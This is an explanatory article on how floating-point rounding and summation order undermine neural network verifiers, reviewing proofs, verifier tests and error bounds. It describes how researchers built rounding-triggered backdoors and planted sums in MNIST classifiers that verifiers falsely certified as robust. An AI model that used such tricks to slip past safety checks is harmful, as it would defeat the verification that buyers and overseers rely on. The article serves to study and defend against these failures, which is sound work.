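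Reasoning models vary more partly because they write longer texts, which give more chances for a token to flip. Yuan and colleagues also found that these models' two most likely tokens are often very close in probability. On MATH500, the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B first diverged after 65 tokens on average in bfloat16, near the start of a long chain of reasoning. In float16, which has three more significant bits, they diverged after 395 tokens.

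A larger batch may well make a result more sensitive to the other prompts in the batch and slightly less sensitive to the hardware. Fu and colleagues changed the other prompts while keeping the GPU and batch size fixed in each comparison, and found that probabilities varied more in larger batches for every model and GPU they tested. Yuan and colleagues instead changed the type and number of GPUs at each batch size, and found slightly less variation in larger batches. For the same DeepSeek model on MATH500, the average standard deviation of the top token's probability fell from 0.38 percentage points at a batch size of 8 to 0.34 at 32.

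## What does it mean to verify every execution?

The usual verification problem concerns the real-arithmetic network $f$. For a region $D$ of inputs and a condition $Q$ on the output, it asks whether

$$\text{for all } x \in D:\quad Q(f(x)).$$

To allow for several executions, Szász and colleagues describe a deployed network with a function whose value is a set. They write $r(x; E)$ for the set of all outputs that have a nonzero probability when the network runs on input $x$ in the deployment environment $E$. If $D_E$ contains the inputs in $D$ that the environment's number format can represent, the deployed problem is to decide whether

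$$\text{for all } x \in D_E \text{ and all } y \in r(x; E):\quad Q(y).$$

The probabilities only determine which outputs belong to the set. An output that appears once in a billion runs counts as much as one that appears every time, and a single bad output makes the property false. (This is too strict for language models that draw tokens at random, because almost any text has some chance of appearing. Those systems need probabilistic properties.)

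The earlier float32 neuron, with products 1, 1 and $2^{24}$ and a bias of $-2^{24}$, has an exact total of 2. The set of totals it can produce depends on the environment.

| Orders that the environment allows | Possible totals |
|---|---|
| The two ones first, then $2^{24}$, then the bias | 2 |
| $2^{24}$ first, then each 1, then the bias | 0 |
| The products in any order, then the bias | 0, 2 |
| All four terms in any order | 0, 1, 2 |

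The total is 1 when one of the ones is lost to rounding as it is added to $2^{24}$ and the other is not, for instance because it is added after the large terms have cancelled. Of the 15 possible trees for four terms, nine give 2, four give 1 and two give 0.

### What else rounding changes

A region of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs, but a float32 program can receive only those that float32 represents, so guarantees need to cover only those. Each coordinate has just over a billion such values between 0 and 1. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) therefore proves guarantees for representable inputs only. A verifier that considers other inputs too may report a counterexample that the program can't receive. Cordeiro and colleagues mention benchmarks from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, on which some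 counterexamples from real-valued verifiers did not exist for a floating-point implementation of the same network.

The weights can change too. If a developer trains a network in float32 and runs it in bfloat16, the software rounds every weight to 8 significant bits, so 0.1 becomes 0.10009765625. The program then approximates a slightly different function, and a proof about the original weights does not cover it. Murray avoids this problem by assuming the weights and biases are already numbers in the deployment format.

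Rounding can also create ties. If two classes have exact scores of $2^{24}$ and $2^{24} + 1$, float32 gives both the same score, so the prediction depends on how the program breaks ties, for example by choosing the first class in its list. A verifier can model this rule or, as in Murray's method, require every margin to be strictly positive.

Finally, rounding can break properties of a function that verifiers rely on. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give the example of SoftSign, $x / (|x| + 1)$, in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. The exact function never decreases as $x$ grows, but in float32 it is 0.9375 at $x = 15$ and about 0.93749994 at the third float32 number above 15. Adding 1 to that number gives a result halfway between two float32 numbers, which rounds up, so the denominator grows by a larger proportion than the numerator. A verifier that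 bounds SoftSign on an interval by evaluating it at the two ends must therefore allow for rounding.

Many verifiers also use a *Lipschitz constant*, a number $L$ such that moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the output by more than $Ld$. Murray points out that a floating-point execution is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. A larger $L$ does not solve this, so the verifier needs a separate bound on the rounding error.

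### Four claims about the same network

Someone who calls a network "verified" might mean any of these:

- The real-arithmetic network is safe, meaning that it satisfies the property on the whole region.
- One fixed way of executing the network is safe.
- Every execution that the environment allows is safe.
- All executions that the environment allows agree, so each input has only one possible output.

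A small example shows how they differ. Suppose a classifier has two classes, $A$ and $B$, and the property requires it to predict $A$ at one input. The score of $A$ is the total of the neuron above, with the bias added last. The score of $B$ is a constant, so the margin of $A$ over $B$ depends on that constant and on the order of the additions.

| Score of $B$ | Exact margin | Margin if the ones come first | Margin if $2^{24}$ comes first |
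|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 (a tie) |
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

When $B$ scores 1, the real-arithmetic network is safe, but a program that always starts from $2^{24}$ predicts the wrong class. An environment that allows both orders therefore allows an unsafe execution, and its executions disagree. So none of the other three claims follows from the safety of the real-arithmetic network. When $B$ scores −1, every execution is safe because it predicts $A$, but the executions still disagree because the score of $A$ can be 0 or 2.

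Agreement between executions does not alone make a network safe either. If $B$ scores 1 and the environment always starts from $2^{24}$, all executions agree on the wrong class. Thinking Machines got a thousand identical answers with batch-invariant kernels, but the test did not check whether the answers were right. Rounding can also correct a mistake. If the property required class $B$ when $B$ scores 1, the real-arithmetic network would violate it, but the program that starts from $2^{24}$ would satisfy it.

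If every execution the environment allows is safe, then any fixed way of executing the network that it allows is also safe. If all allowed executions give the same output for each input, verifying one fixed way covers the rest. Verification is therefore simpler in an environment that allows only one execution per input.

The usual definition of robustness refers to "the class predicted at $x^*$", but in the deployed problem two executions can predict different classes at $x^*$. The property must therefore specify a class $y$ and require every execution on every representable input in the region to predict $y$. If executions disagree at $x^*$, no $y$ satisfies this requirement, and the deployed network is not robust there even for $\varepsilon = 0$.

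### Who decides what the environment allows?

The file that a verifier reads usually doesn't specify the environment. Most verifiers take networks in ONNX, a format for exchanging trained networks between programs. An ONNX file contains the weights and operations, but doesn't specify the order of additions within an operation. Cordeiro and colleagues found that even the definitions of operations can be vague. The documentation described convolution, the sliding dot product used in many image networks, only as an operation that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".

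They call the resulting problem the *implementation gap*. A developer converts a working network to ONNX, and the verifier proves a property of the converted network. Nothing establishes that the proof applies to the original program, but most papers on verification assume that it does. The ONNX file also does not specify every detail of how the network is computed. For example, the software that runs it may compute a convolution with a direct loop, a matrix product, a Fourier transform or Winograd's method, which uses fewer multiplications but produces larger rounding errors. Cordeiro and colleagues report that PyTorch and Keras let developers fix the choice of algorithm but that ONNX's own runtime does not.

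Someone therefore has to decide which executions to include. One option is to verify a single program. Manino and colleagues wrote networks as self-contained C files whose source code sets the order of operations. Library functions such as the exponential can still differ, so in one experiment they also supplied the code for these functions. They ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 examples, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% of the examples and an incorrect one for 3%. A proof for such a C file would be precise, but it would not cover a GPU library that adds the same terms in another order.

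Murray covers a much broader set of executions. The method assumes a fixed format, such as float32, and rounding to nearest. It also assumes *gradual underflow*, which keeps very small results at reduced precision instead of replacing them with zero, though an extension in the appendix covers processors that do replace them. Within these limits, the terms of each dot product can be added in any order, including orders that no library uses. The assumptions still exclude some real systems. A float32 program falls outside them if its matrix products run in TF32, because that format rounds the inputs first. A network with tanh activations also falls outside them, because implementations of tanh round.

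A proof for a wide environment carries over to any narrower one inside it. If every execution in $E$ is also possible in $E'$, then

$$r(x; E) \subseteq r(x; E'),$$

and a property of every output in the larger set holds for the smaller set too. The disadvantage is that the verifier may reject a network because of executions that never happen. In the example where $B$ scores 1, a library that always adds the ones first makes the classifier safe in practice, but a verifier that allows every order can't certify it. If the verifier assumes the library's current order instead, it can certify the classifier, and the proof stops applying as soon as an update changes that order.

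As a compromise, a verifier could restrict the environment to the accumulation orders measured on existing software and hardware, which might allow more proofs. FPRev, a tool that *TAO* (2025) cites, reconstructs these orders. But the measurements cover only the configurations that someone has tested, and an autotuner can select a different kernel after a restart.

The choice of environment also affects security. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) observe in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that the person who submits a network for verification may also control how it runs afterwards. If the certificate covers only the network's structure, a dishonest developer can pick whichever order of addition produces the bad behaviour. A certificate that names its environment at least lets the buyer check whether the deployed system matches it.

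### Early false certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding could invalidate a verifier's answers about an ordinary trained network. They attacked MIPVerify, which was supposed to be sound and complete. MIPVerify turns the property being checked into an optimisation problem for Gurobi, a commercial solver that works in float64.

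Their method looks for an input whose smallest margin in the surrounding region is barely positive. Any continuous network has such inputs if it is robust at one input and assigns another to a different class. The smallest margin changes continuously as the input moves. It is positive for the robust input and negative for the other, so it takes every small positive value somewhere between them. Training can make such inputs rarer in practice, but it can't remove them.

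To find a false robustness claim, Jia and Rinard darkened a natural image until changing the brightness factor by another ten-millionth would have made MIPVerify stop certifying it as robust. They used the verifier to find the nearby image with almost the smallest margin, then randomly changed its pixels by up to 0.0000002 until the real program misclassified it. They searched for misclassified images separately for each of five convolution implementations available in PyTorch, two on CPUs and three on GPUs, because their rounding errors differed. They found false robustness claims for all five.

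Zombori and colleagues attacked the same verifier by building a network that exploits the solver's rounding. One neuron adds $\omega$, $-\omega$ and a bias of 1, where $\omega$ is larger than $2^{53}$. The exact total is 1, and the network computes it correctly because it adds the bias last. A solver gets 0 if it in effect adds the 1 to $\omega$ first, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Three solvers missed the network's true behaviour in all 8,500 parameter settings that the researchers tried.

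They then used this neuron as a switch for a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. When the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network shifts its prediction to the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so ordinary tests never trigger the backdoor. An attacker can trigger it on any test image with a change inside the radius of 0.1 that the verifier examined, so the network has an adversarial error of 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier. Randomly changing each weight by up to a billionth of its size is a fairly effective defence. The two large weights then no longer cancel exactly, which disables the backdoor about half the time. In one case where the backdoor still worked, the verifier detected it for 98.3% of the test images.

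The two attacks exposed different errors. Zombori and colleagues' backdoor exists in the real-arithmetic network, and the verifier missed it because its solver rounded badly. Careful outward rounding would have prevented the miss. Jia and Rinard compared the verifier with one implementation at a time. The verifier and the implementation both had rounding errors, so either could have caused a false claim.

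Murray's experiments isolate the effect of the network's rounding by using a certifier with a formally verified implementation that computes in exact fractions, so its answers are correct for the real-arithmetic network. For three image classifiers, Murray still found certified inputs that float32 execution classified differently from a neighbour within the certified radius, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In float16, the radii were between about 0.0004 and 0.009. A search around ordinary test images at the usual radii, 0.141 to 0.3, found no such failures in float32. The search could have missed some, but the result suggests that rounding rarely matters for these networks at those radii.

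That changes if an attacker can set the weights. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. This barely changed the network in real arithmetic, and its test accuracy in float32 fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but for 24 of them the search now found an image within that radius that float32 execution classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

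These attacks needed only one execution per input, since a single bad execution refutes a claim about all executions. But a network that withstands the attacks when its additions run in one order could still fail in another. Zombori and colleagues had already concluded that, when additions run in parallel, a verifier's answer must hold for every possible grouping and ordering. In 2025, two of that group, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, worked with Szász to test whether verifiers whose bounds are sound for real arithmetic meet this requirement.

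## Do existing verifiers cover every order of calculation?

Szász and colleagues argue that no verifier they know of covers every order of calculation. A verifier is *sound for real arithmetic* if its proofs hold for the real-arithmetic network, and *sound for deployment* if they hold for every execution that the deployment environment allows. Szász and colleagues call these properties theoretical and practical soundness. Many verifiers are claimed to be sound for real arithmetic, and some are also claimed to be sound for deployment. They prove that the usual ways of making a verifier sound for real arithmetic do not make it sound for deployment, then test existing verifiers on networks built to expose the difference.

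The proofs concern only the addition of constants, without weights or ReLUs. Each input is a single number that the format can represent, so its interval has zero length. This is enough because every neuron contains a sum, and a method that can miss a possible total here can also miss one inside a network.

### What interval arithmetic guarantees

A verifier that uses interval arithmetic has to add the terms in some order. Proposition 6.1 in the paper states that the resulting interval contains the exact sum. Its proof also shows that the interval contains the total a program gets by adding the same terms in the same order and format.

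The proof works up the summation tree from the leaves. A leaf is a constant $x$ with interval $[x, x]$, which contains it. At any higher node, the program adds two numbers $x$ and $y$ that it has already computed. Suppose the verifier's intervals $[x_l, x_u]$ and $[y_l, y_u]$ contain them. Write $\oplus$ for addition with the program's rounding rule, and $\oplus_\downarrow$ and $\oplus_\uparrow$ for addition that rounds down and up. Then

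$$x_l \oplus_\downarrow y_l \;\le\; x_l \oplus y_l \;\le\; x \oplus y \;\le\; x_u \oplus y_u \;\le\; x_u \oplus_\uparrow y_u.$$

The outer inequalities hold because no rounding rule gives less than rounding down or more than rounding up. The inner ones hold because larger inputs never produce a smaller rounded sum. The two ends of the chain are the bounds the verifier computes for this node, so those bounds contain the program's result. Repeating the argument at every node up to the root proves the claim.

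In an environment that always uses one known tree, a verifier that follows this tree in the right format is therefore sound for deployment. If the environment allows a few known trees, the verifier can run once for each. For a single sum, two trees would be enough even if the environment allows very many. The interval for the tree with the smallest possible total contains that total, so the interval's lower end is a valid lower bound for every order. The tree with the largest total gives a valid upper bound in the same way. The verifier would first have to find these two trees.

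### Sums that interval arithmetic misses

An arbitrary tree does not work, as the running example shows. A float32 verifier that adds 1, 1 and $2^{24}$ with the ones first gets

$$[1,1] + [1,1] = [2,2], \qquad [2,2] + [2^{24}, 2^{24}] = [2^{24}+2,\ 2^{24}+2].$$

The interval is a single point because outward rounding widens an interval only when a step needs rounding, and neither step does. A program that starts from $2^{24}$ gets a total of $2^{24}$, which is outside the interval. If the verifier also starts from $2^{24}$, it gets $[2^{24},\ 2^{24}+4]$, which contains both totals. Whether the verifier's bounds cover every execution therefore depends on the order its programmers chose.

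Proposition 6.2 generalizes this. In any environment that allows every tree and uses IEEE 754 arithmetic with one fixed rounding rule, some tree and input give a total outside the verifier's interval. The same three numbers prove it for rounding to nearest, rounding down and rounding towards zero. With rounding up, the program that starts from $2^{24}$ gets $2^{24}+4$ instead, which is above the interval. Always rounding up keeps the lower bound safe for a plain sum, because the total can never fall below the exact sum. A network's lower bounds can still fail, because the network can multiply the sum by a negative weight, which turns an excess into a shortfall.

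More precise arithmetic in the verifier makes the problem worse. In float64 every order gives $2^{24}+2$, so a float64 verifier misses the float32 total of $2^{24}$ whichever order it follows. Szász and colleagues say people often misunderstand this point. Exact arithmetic would remove the verifier's own errors, but it would still analyze the real-arithmetic network.

It would be convenient if sorting the terms always found the smallest total. Starting with the largest number does so for 1, 1 and $2^{24}$, because both ones are lost. Proposition 6.3 shows that this rule fails in general. With rounding to nearest, take $2^{24}$ and three copies of 1.25. From largest to smallest, each 1.25 is more than half a gap, so the total rounds up every time:

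$$2^{24} \;\to\; 2^{24}+2 \;\to\; 2^{24}+4 \;\to\; 2^{24}+6.$$

Adding the small numbers first gives 3.75, and $2^{24}+3.75$ rounds to $2^{24}+4$, which is the smallest possible total. Sorting in descending order gives the minimum in one example but not in the other.

With rounding down, adding the numbers in ascending or descending order doesn't always give the smallest possible sum. In the paper's example, the numbers are $2^{24}-1$, 3 and 2, and both sorted orders give the exact sum, $2^{24}+4$. Adding 2 to $2^{24}-1$ first gives $2^{24}+1$, which rounds down to $2^{24}$. Adding 3 then gives $2^{24}+3$, which rounds down to $2^{24}+2$. Proposition 6.3 rules out only descending order (by value or by absolute value), so another rule could still work, though Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme order is computationally hard in general.

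### DeepPoly, CROWN and zonotopes

Most current verifiers use methods more precise than plain intervals, such as the polyhedra methods DeepPoly and the CROWN family. To bound a neuron, these methods substitute the linear formulas of earlier layers into one another until only the network's inputs remain, and then evaluate the result. This tracks connections between values, such as those created by the shared neuron in the toy classifier.

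When a sum's terms are independent constants, the method has no connections between them to track. Its formula for the total is the sum itself, which a careful implementation evaluates with interval arithmetic in its own order. The method therefore reduces to ordinary interval arithmetic and has the same gap.

Zonotope methods such as DeepZ and RefineZono need a separate proof because they widen their intervals on purpose. The technique, which comes from a 2004 paper by Antoine Miné, adds an allowance for the rounding in the network's own additions. As Szász and colleagues describe it, adding the intervals $a = [a_l, a_u]$ and $b = [b_l, b_u]$ gives

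$$[a_l \oplus_\downarrow b_l,\ a_u \oplus_\uparrow b_u] + \varepsilon(a) + \varepsilon(b) + m\,[-1, 1],$$

$$\varepsilon(a) = \max(|a_l|, |a_u|)\cdot[-2^{-p},\ 2^{-p}].$$

Here $p$ is the number of stored significand bits, 23 for float32, and $m$ is the smallest positive number in the format. These intervals are strictly wider than ordinary ones, so they still contain the result of calculating in the verifier's own order (Proposition 6.4).

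The extra width covers the running example. When the verifier adds the ones first, the allowance for $2^{24}$ is $2^{24} \times 2^{-23} = 2$, which reduces the lower bound from $2^{24}+2$ to about $2^{24}$. Proposition 6.5 therefore uses nine ones. A program that starts from $2^{24}$ loses all nine to rounding and still gets $2^{24}$. A verifier that adds the ones first has a lower bound slightly below 9 before the last step. Adding $2^{24}$ and rounding down then gives $2^{24}+8$. Even if the allowances and their rounding reduce this bound by a little more than 4, it stays above $2^{24}$.

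The allowance fails because it depends on the size of the numbers in each addition, and the verifier makes only one addition that involves $2^{24}$. The program that starts from $2^{24}$ makes nine such additions, and each can lose a 1. Adding more ones increases the loss but hardly changes the allowance.

### Tests on ten verifier configurations

To test real software, Szász and colleagues started from an MNIST classifier that earlier researchers had trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They made copies of it and added a sum to each. The value of the sum depends only on the precision or summation order of the environment, not on the image. One value leaves the predictions unchanged, and another makes the network predict the wrong digit.

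The table lists the sums in their default order, from left to right. $\omega$ is $2^{24}$ in float32 and $2^{53}$ in float64. Above $\omega$, the format cannot represent every whole number.

| Test | Terms | Default total | Total that changes the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | $\omega$, 1, $-\omega$ | 0 in the format that $\omega$ belongs to, 1 in a more precise one | The value in the chosen format |
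| Order, easy | Four of $\omega/4$, then 1, then four of $-\omega/4$, all repeated 15 times | 0 | Anything above 0 |
| Order, medium | 512 of $2/512$, then $\omega$, $-\omega$ | 2 | 0 |
| Order, hard | 512 ones, then $\omega$, $-\omega$ | 512 | 0 |

The difficulty ratings describe how easily interval arithmetic finds the second value. In the easy test, the running total is about $\omega$ when each 1 is added, so the sum must be rounded, which widens the interval. The final interval in the default order is $[0, 30]$, which covers every possible total.

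In the medium test, if $-\omega$ comes last, the default order adds 2 to $\omega$ exactly, and the interval excludes 0. Any other order of the remaining terms adds at least one small term after $\omega$, where rounding down removes it, so the interval includes 0. In the hard test, adding two ones before $\omega$ raises the lower bound permanently, so the interval includes 0 only if $\omega$ is first or second among the 513 terms before $-\omega$.

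The researchers first checked that the modified networks misbehave in practice. They ran the order tests in PyTorch and Flux, on one CPU and one GPU, with batches of 1 and 10 images. These are the accuracies on MNIST.

| Test | Batch size | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Easy | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |
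| Medium | 1 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Medium | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Hard | 1 or 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |

An accuracy of 0.11% means that the network gets almost every image wrong. Its few correct answers come from images that the original network misclassified. In PyTorch on the GPU, the easy network fails on single images and works normally on batches of ten. In Flux on the CPU, it does the opposite. The precision networks also behave as designed, with 98.11% accuracy in one format and 0.11% in the other. None of the eight environments triggers the hard network.

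The verifiers then examined the first 100 test images with a radius of 0.1. Because each network can misclassify nearly everything, a verifier passes a test only if it certifies none of the images. The ten configurations were:

- MIPVerify, which combines interval arithmetic with an optimisation solver;
- DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono, all part of ERAN, a verification framework from ETH Zurich (the last two add a solver to the first two);
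- MN-BaB, three versions of β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, which repeatedly split a problem into smaller cases and bound each one.

Nine of the ten verifiers ran in float64, and one of the β-CROWN versions ran in float32. All ten passed the easy test, only the four ERAN configurations passed the medium test, and none passed the hard test or the precision test. A verifier that failed a test typically certified as many images as it did for the unmodified network (97 for most verifiers, 96 for DeepPoly and 94 for DeepZ).

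Some of the passes were due more to luck than to good bounds. MIPVerify and MN-BaB passed the easy test because their own arithmetic triggered the bad behaviour, so the network they analysed misclassified the original images. Szász and colleagues suggest that the ERAN verifiers passed the medium test because their intervals were wider, or because they happened to add in a different order. The widening formula used by both DeepPoly and DeepZ supports the first explanation for those two verifiers. Its allowance of about 2 for $\omega$ is just enough to lower a bound of 2 to 0. In the hard test, the same allowance leaves the lower bound above 500.

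The medium test gives the clearest evidence against the verifiers. Six configurations certified 97 of 100 images for a network that misclassifies almost every image when run in Flux on a GPU one image at a time. Whether the hard test counts against the verifiers depends on what they ought to cover, because no execution in the experiment showed the behaviour that they missed. The paper argues that verifiers should allow for every order of calculation, since nobody can reliably list the orders that a complex environment uses.

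The precision test ran a float64 verifier on a network that fails only in float32. Failing this test disproves a guarantee that covers every format, but not one that covers only float64 executions. Miné's technique lets a verifier use higher precision than the network, provided that $p$ matches the network's format. With $p = 23$, the allowance for $2^{24}$ would have been 2, and the interval would have included the float32 total of 0. The failures of DeepPoly and DeepZ suggest that they used the float64 value, $p = 52$, which makes the allowance negligible.

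The experiment also tested implementations, which can be less rigorous than the methods in the proofs. According to Szász and colleagues, the software behind β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN does not account for rounding errors, and MN-BaB only adds a small constant in certain places. Careful outward rounding would improve these verifiers' guarantees for the real-arithmetic network, but by Proposition 6.2 it would not make them sound for every order of calculation.

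Zombori and colleagues' backdoor, which exploits errors in optimisation solvers, misled only three of the eight configurations that completed its test. Bound propagation in the default order detects it. The hard and precision tests misled verifiers whether or not they use solvers, because these tests exploit how the deployed network runs rather than a mistake in solving the verification problem.

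### GPUPoly's claim to cover every order

Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, make the opposite claim for their verifier, GPUPoly. It is a fast implementation of DeepPoly for GPUs and took a median of 34.5 milliseconds per image on a network with almost a million neurons. They say its output should contain "all results possible under different rounding modes and execution orders". They knew about the attacks of Jia and Rinard and of Zombori and colleagues, and added checks to rule them out. These checks double the memory that GPUPoly needs and more than double the number of operations.

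GPUPoly does all its calculations with intervals and outward rounding. It also widens every term of every sum before adding it, replacing the term with the next floating-point number below for a lower bound and the next one above for an upper bound. This widening is meant to account for floating-point addition not being associative, and Müller and colleagues refer to Miné's paper for the details.

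According to Murray, GPUPoly rounds each product to nearest, moves the result one step outwards, and adds it to the running total with outward rounding. It makes no further allowance for the additions. A comment in the source code nevertheless states that the user may evaluate the network "in any order for additions". Murray uses the same argument as in Proposition 6.1 to explain why the bounds hold when the network adds in the same order as GPUPoly, but takes the claim as given for other orders.

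Widening each term by one step accounts for the rounding of products. Whichever rounding rule the network uses, the rounded product lies at most one step from the product rounded to nearest, so the widened term contains it. But one step per term may not be enough to cover the rounding in a long series of additions.

Adding nine ones and $2^{24}$ by hand shows the problem. Suppose GPUPoly adds the ones first in float32, where the gap between neighbouring numbers grows from 1 to 2 at $2^{24}$.

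| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each 1 after widening | $1 - 2^{-24}$ | $1 + 2^{-23}$ |
| Sum of the nine ones | Slightly below 9 | Slightly above 9 |
| $2^{24}$ after widening | $2^{24} - 1$ | $2^{24} + 2$ |
| Total before rounding | Slightly below $2^{24} + 8$ | Slightly above $2^{24} + 11$ |
| Total after outward rounding | $2^{24} + 6$ | $2^{24} + 12$ |

The interval contains the exact sum, $2^{24}+9$, but not $2^{24}$, which is the total when a program starts from $2^{24}$ and adds the ones one by one. Four ones are enough to exclude $2^{24}$, since the lower bound is then $2^{24}+2$. With 512 ones, as in the hard test, the lower bound is $2^{24}+510$. If GPUPoly also starts from $2^{24}$, the rule gives $[2^{24}-1,\ 2^{24}+20]$ for the nine ones, which contains $2^{24}$. In float64, where ERAN normally runs GPUPoly, the interval can miss the program's total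 in the same way, with $2^{53}$ in place of $2^{24}$.

This calculation applies the published rule to a single sum, and nobody seems to have published a test of GPUPoly itself on this case. Szász and colleagues tested DeepPoly on a CPU but did not test GPUPoly. In a whole network, GPUPoly might add in a more favourable order, or its other approximations might widen the bounds enough to include the missing total. But the rule alone does not guarantee that the bounds cover every order of execution.

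### Are the test networks too artificial?

The tests refute a universal guarantee because one false certificate is enough, even if nobody trains a network to contain 512 ones next to $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$. Szász and colleagues acknowledge that the large weights are easy to spot and describe their motivation as theoretical.

The 97 false certificates out of 100 do not measure how often β-CROWN or MIPVerify is wrong about ordinary networks. All the modified networks came from one host classifier, and the researchers chose the sums to make rounding matter as much as possible. Murray's search on ordinary networks is more relevant to that error rate, and it found no float32 failures at the usual radii.

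Some evidence suggests that order can matter even without planted sums. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who produced misclassifications just by permuting the order of additions. How much these findings matter depends on who supplies the network. Developers who check their own model have little reason to expect planted sums, but a buyer cannot assume there are none.

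Papers from 2026 use "sound" in different senses. Murray cites the attacks of Szász and colleagues, yet lists DeepZ and DeepPoly among the verifiers that are sound for floating-point execution. The two papers conflict less than they seem to if Murray means soundness for executions in the verifier's own format and order. Propositions 6.1 and 6.4 support that narrower claim for careful implementations. Murray also leaves hardware-specific kernels, fused operations and reduced-precision accelerators to future work, arguing that a mismatch between the assumed and the actual arithmetic undermines any verifier.

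*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certification methods, reports growing attention to the gap between theorems about real numbers and the programs that issue certificates. Its main example, however, comes from flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in the reference code of a certifier called GloRo, not from the order of calculation. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images, although attacks within the certified distance succeeded on an even larger share. The survey also warns that a common method of estimating Lipschitz constants approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large, even if the network adds everything in one fixed order.

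Szász and colleagues do not propose a verifier that is sound for deployment. They expect that one would need strong assumptions about the environment to keep the computation feasible, and they recommend environments with a single known summation tree. Their proofs do not rule out a verifier that uses a lower bound on the smallest total and an upper bound on the largest. Such a verifier would also be sound, and it would not have to find either total exactly.

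## Which guarantees hold for every order of summation?

The classical theory of rounding errors supplies an interval that contains every total a program can get, whatever its order of addition.

### A bound that doesn't depend on the tree

Suppose a program adds $n$ floating-point numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Each addition returns the exact sum of its two inputs multiplied by $1 + \delta$, where $|\delta| \le u$. (This includes very small results, because a sum below the format's normal range is exact. It excludes overflow, which needs its own check.) On its way from a leaf of the summation tree to the root, $x_i$ passes through a series of additions, and each of them multiplies its contribution by another factor of this kind. The program's total is therefore

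$$\hat{s} = \sum_i x_i(1 + \theta_i), \qquad 1 + \theta_i = \prod_k (1 + \delta_k),$$

where the product runs over the additions above $x_i$. If there are $h$ of them, $|\theta_i|$ is at most $(1+u)^h - 1$. The whole tree contains only $n-1$ additions, so no number can pass through more than that. If $s$ is the exact sum, then for every tree

$$|\hat{s} - s| \;\le\; \big((1+u)^{n-1} - 1\big)\sum_i |x_i|.$$

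For 1, 1 and $2^{24}$ in float32, the factor is slightly more than $2u = 2^{-23}$ and the bound is about 2.0000003. The interval around the exact sum runs from just below $2^{24}$ to just above $2^{24}+4$, so it contains both $2^{24}$ and $2^{24}+2$. Its lower end is almost as high as it can be, because a program that starts from $2^{24}$ loses 2. Unlike the result of plain interval arithmetic, the bound does not depend on the order in which the verifier adds the numbers. Szász (2025) shows that plain interval arithmetic has this dependence in both float32 and float64, in slides about the attack on existing verifiers.

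The bound also covers the sums that the zonotope methods failed on. For nine ones and $2^{24}$, it allows an error of slightly more than 9, so the interval includes $2^{24}$. In the hard test, with 512 ones followed by $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$, the exact total is 512 and the bound is about 1,026, so the interval includes 0. In the precision test, the interval is about $1 \pm 4$, which also includes 0. A verifier that used this bound for the planted sums would have passed both tests if it took $u$ from the network's format rather than its own.

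The bound is loose when terms cancel because it grows with the sum of their absolute values. The neuron with products 1, 1 and $2^{24}$ and a bias of $-2^{24}$ can give only 0, 1 or 2, but the bound allows any value from about −4 to 8.

### Tree height and number format

If the deployment environment guarantees that no tree is taller than $h$, the exponent $n-1$ can be replaced by $h$. The verifier doesn't need to know anything else about the tree. For a balanced tree, $h$ is only about $\log_2 n$. A kernel that adds 1,024 numbers as 32 serial sums of 32, then adds the 32 results serially, has a height of 62. These are the relative errors that the bound allows for 1,024 numbers:

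| Format | Any order (up to 1,023 additions) | Balanced tree (10 additions) |
|---|---|---|
| float64 | 0.0000000000001 | 0.000000000000001 |
| float32 | 0.00006 | 0.0000006 |
| float16 | 0.65 | 0.005 |
| bfloat16 | 53 | 0.04 |

Here "relative" means relative to the sum of absolute values, so 53 provides no useful information about the result. The last two rows apply only if the program rounds every partial sum to 16 bits. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in float32, which needs a different analysis.

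A dot product also rounds each product before adding it, so each term goes through at most $n$ roundings instead of $n-1$. The resulting factor is usually called $\gamma_n$. Murray defines it as $(1+u)^n - 1$, while many textbooks use the slightly larger $nu/(1-nu)$, which is valid only if $nu < 1$. The same count covers fused multiply-adds, since they only remove roundings.

### Bounds that hold with high probability

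Rounding errors often cancel, so a worst-case bound can be much larger than the typical error. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, also derive bounds for networks that grow with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. They treat the $\delta$s as random variables with mean zero, and assume that earlier errors do not shift the mean of later ones. For any $\lambda > 0$, a product of $n$ factors then satisfies

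$$|\theta| \;\le\; \lambda\sqrt{n}\,u + O(u^2) \quad\text{with probability at least } 1 - 2e^{-\lambda^2/2}.$$

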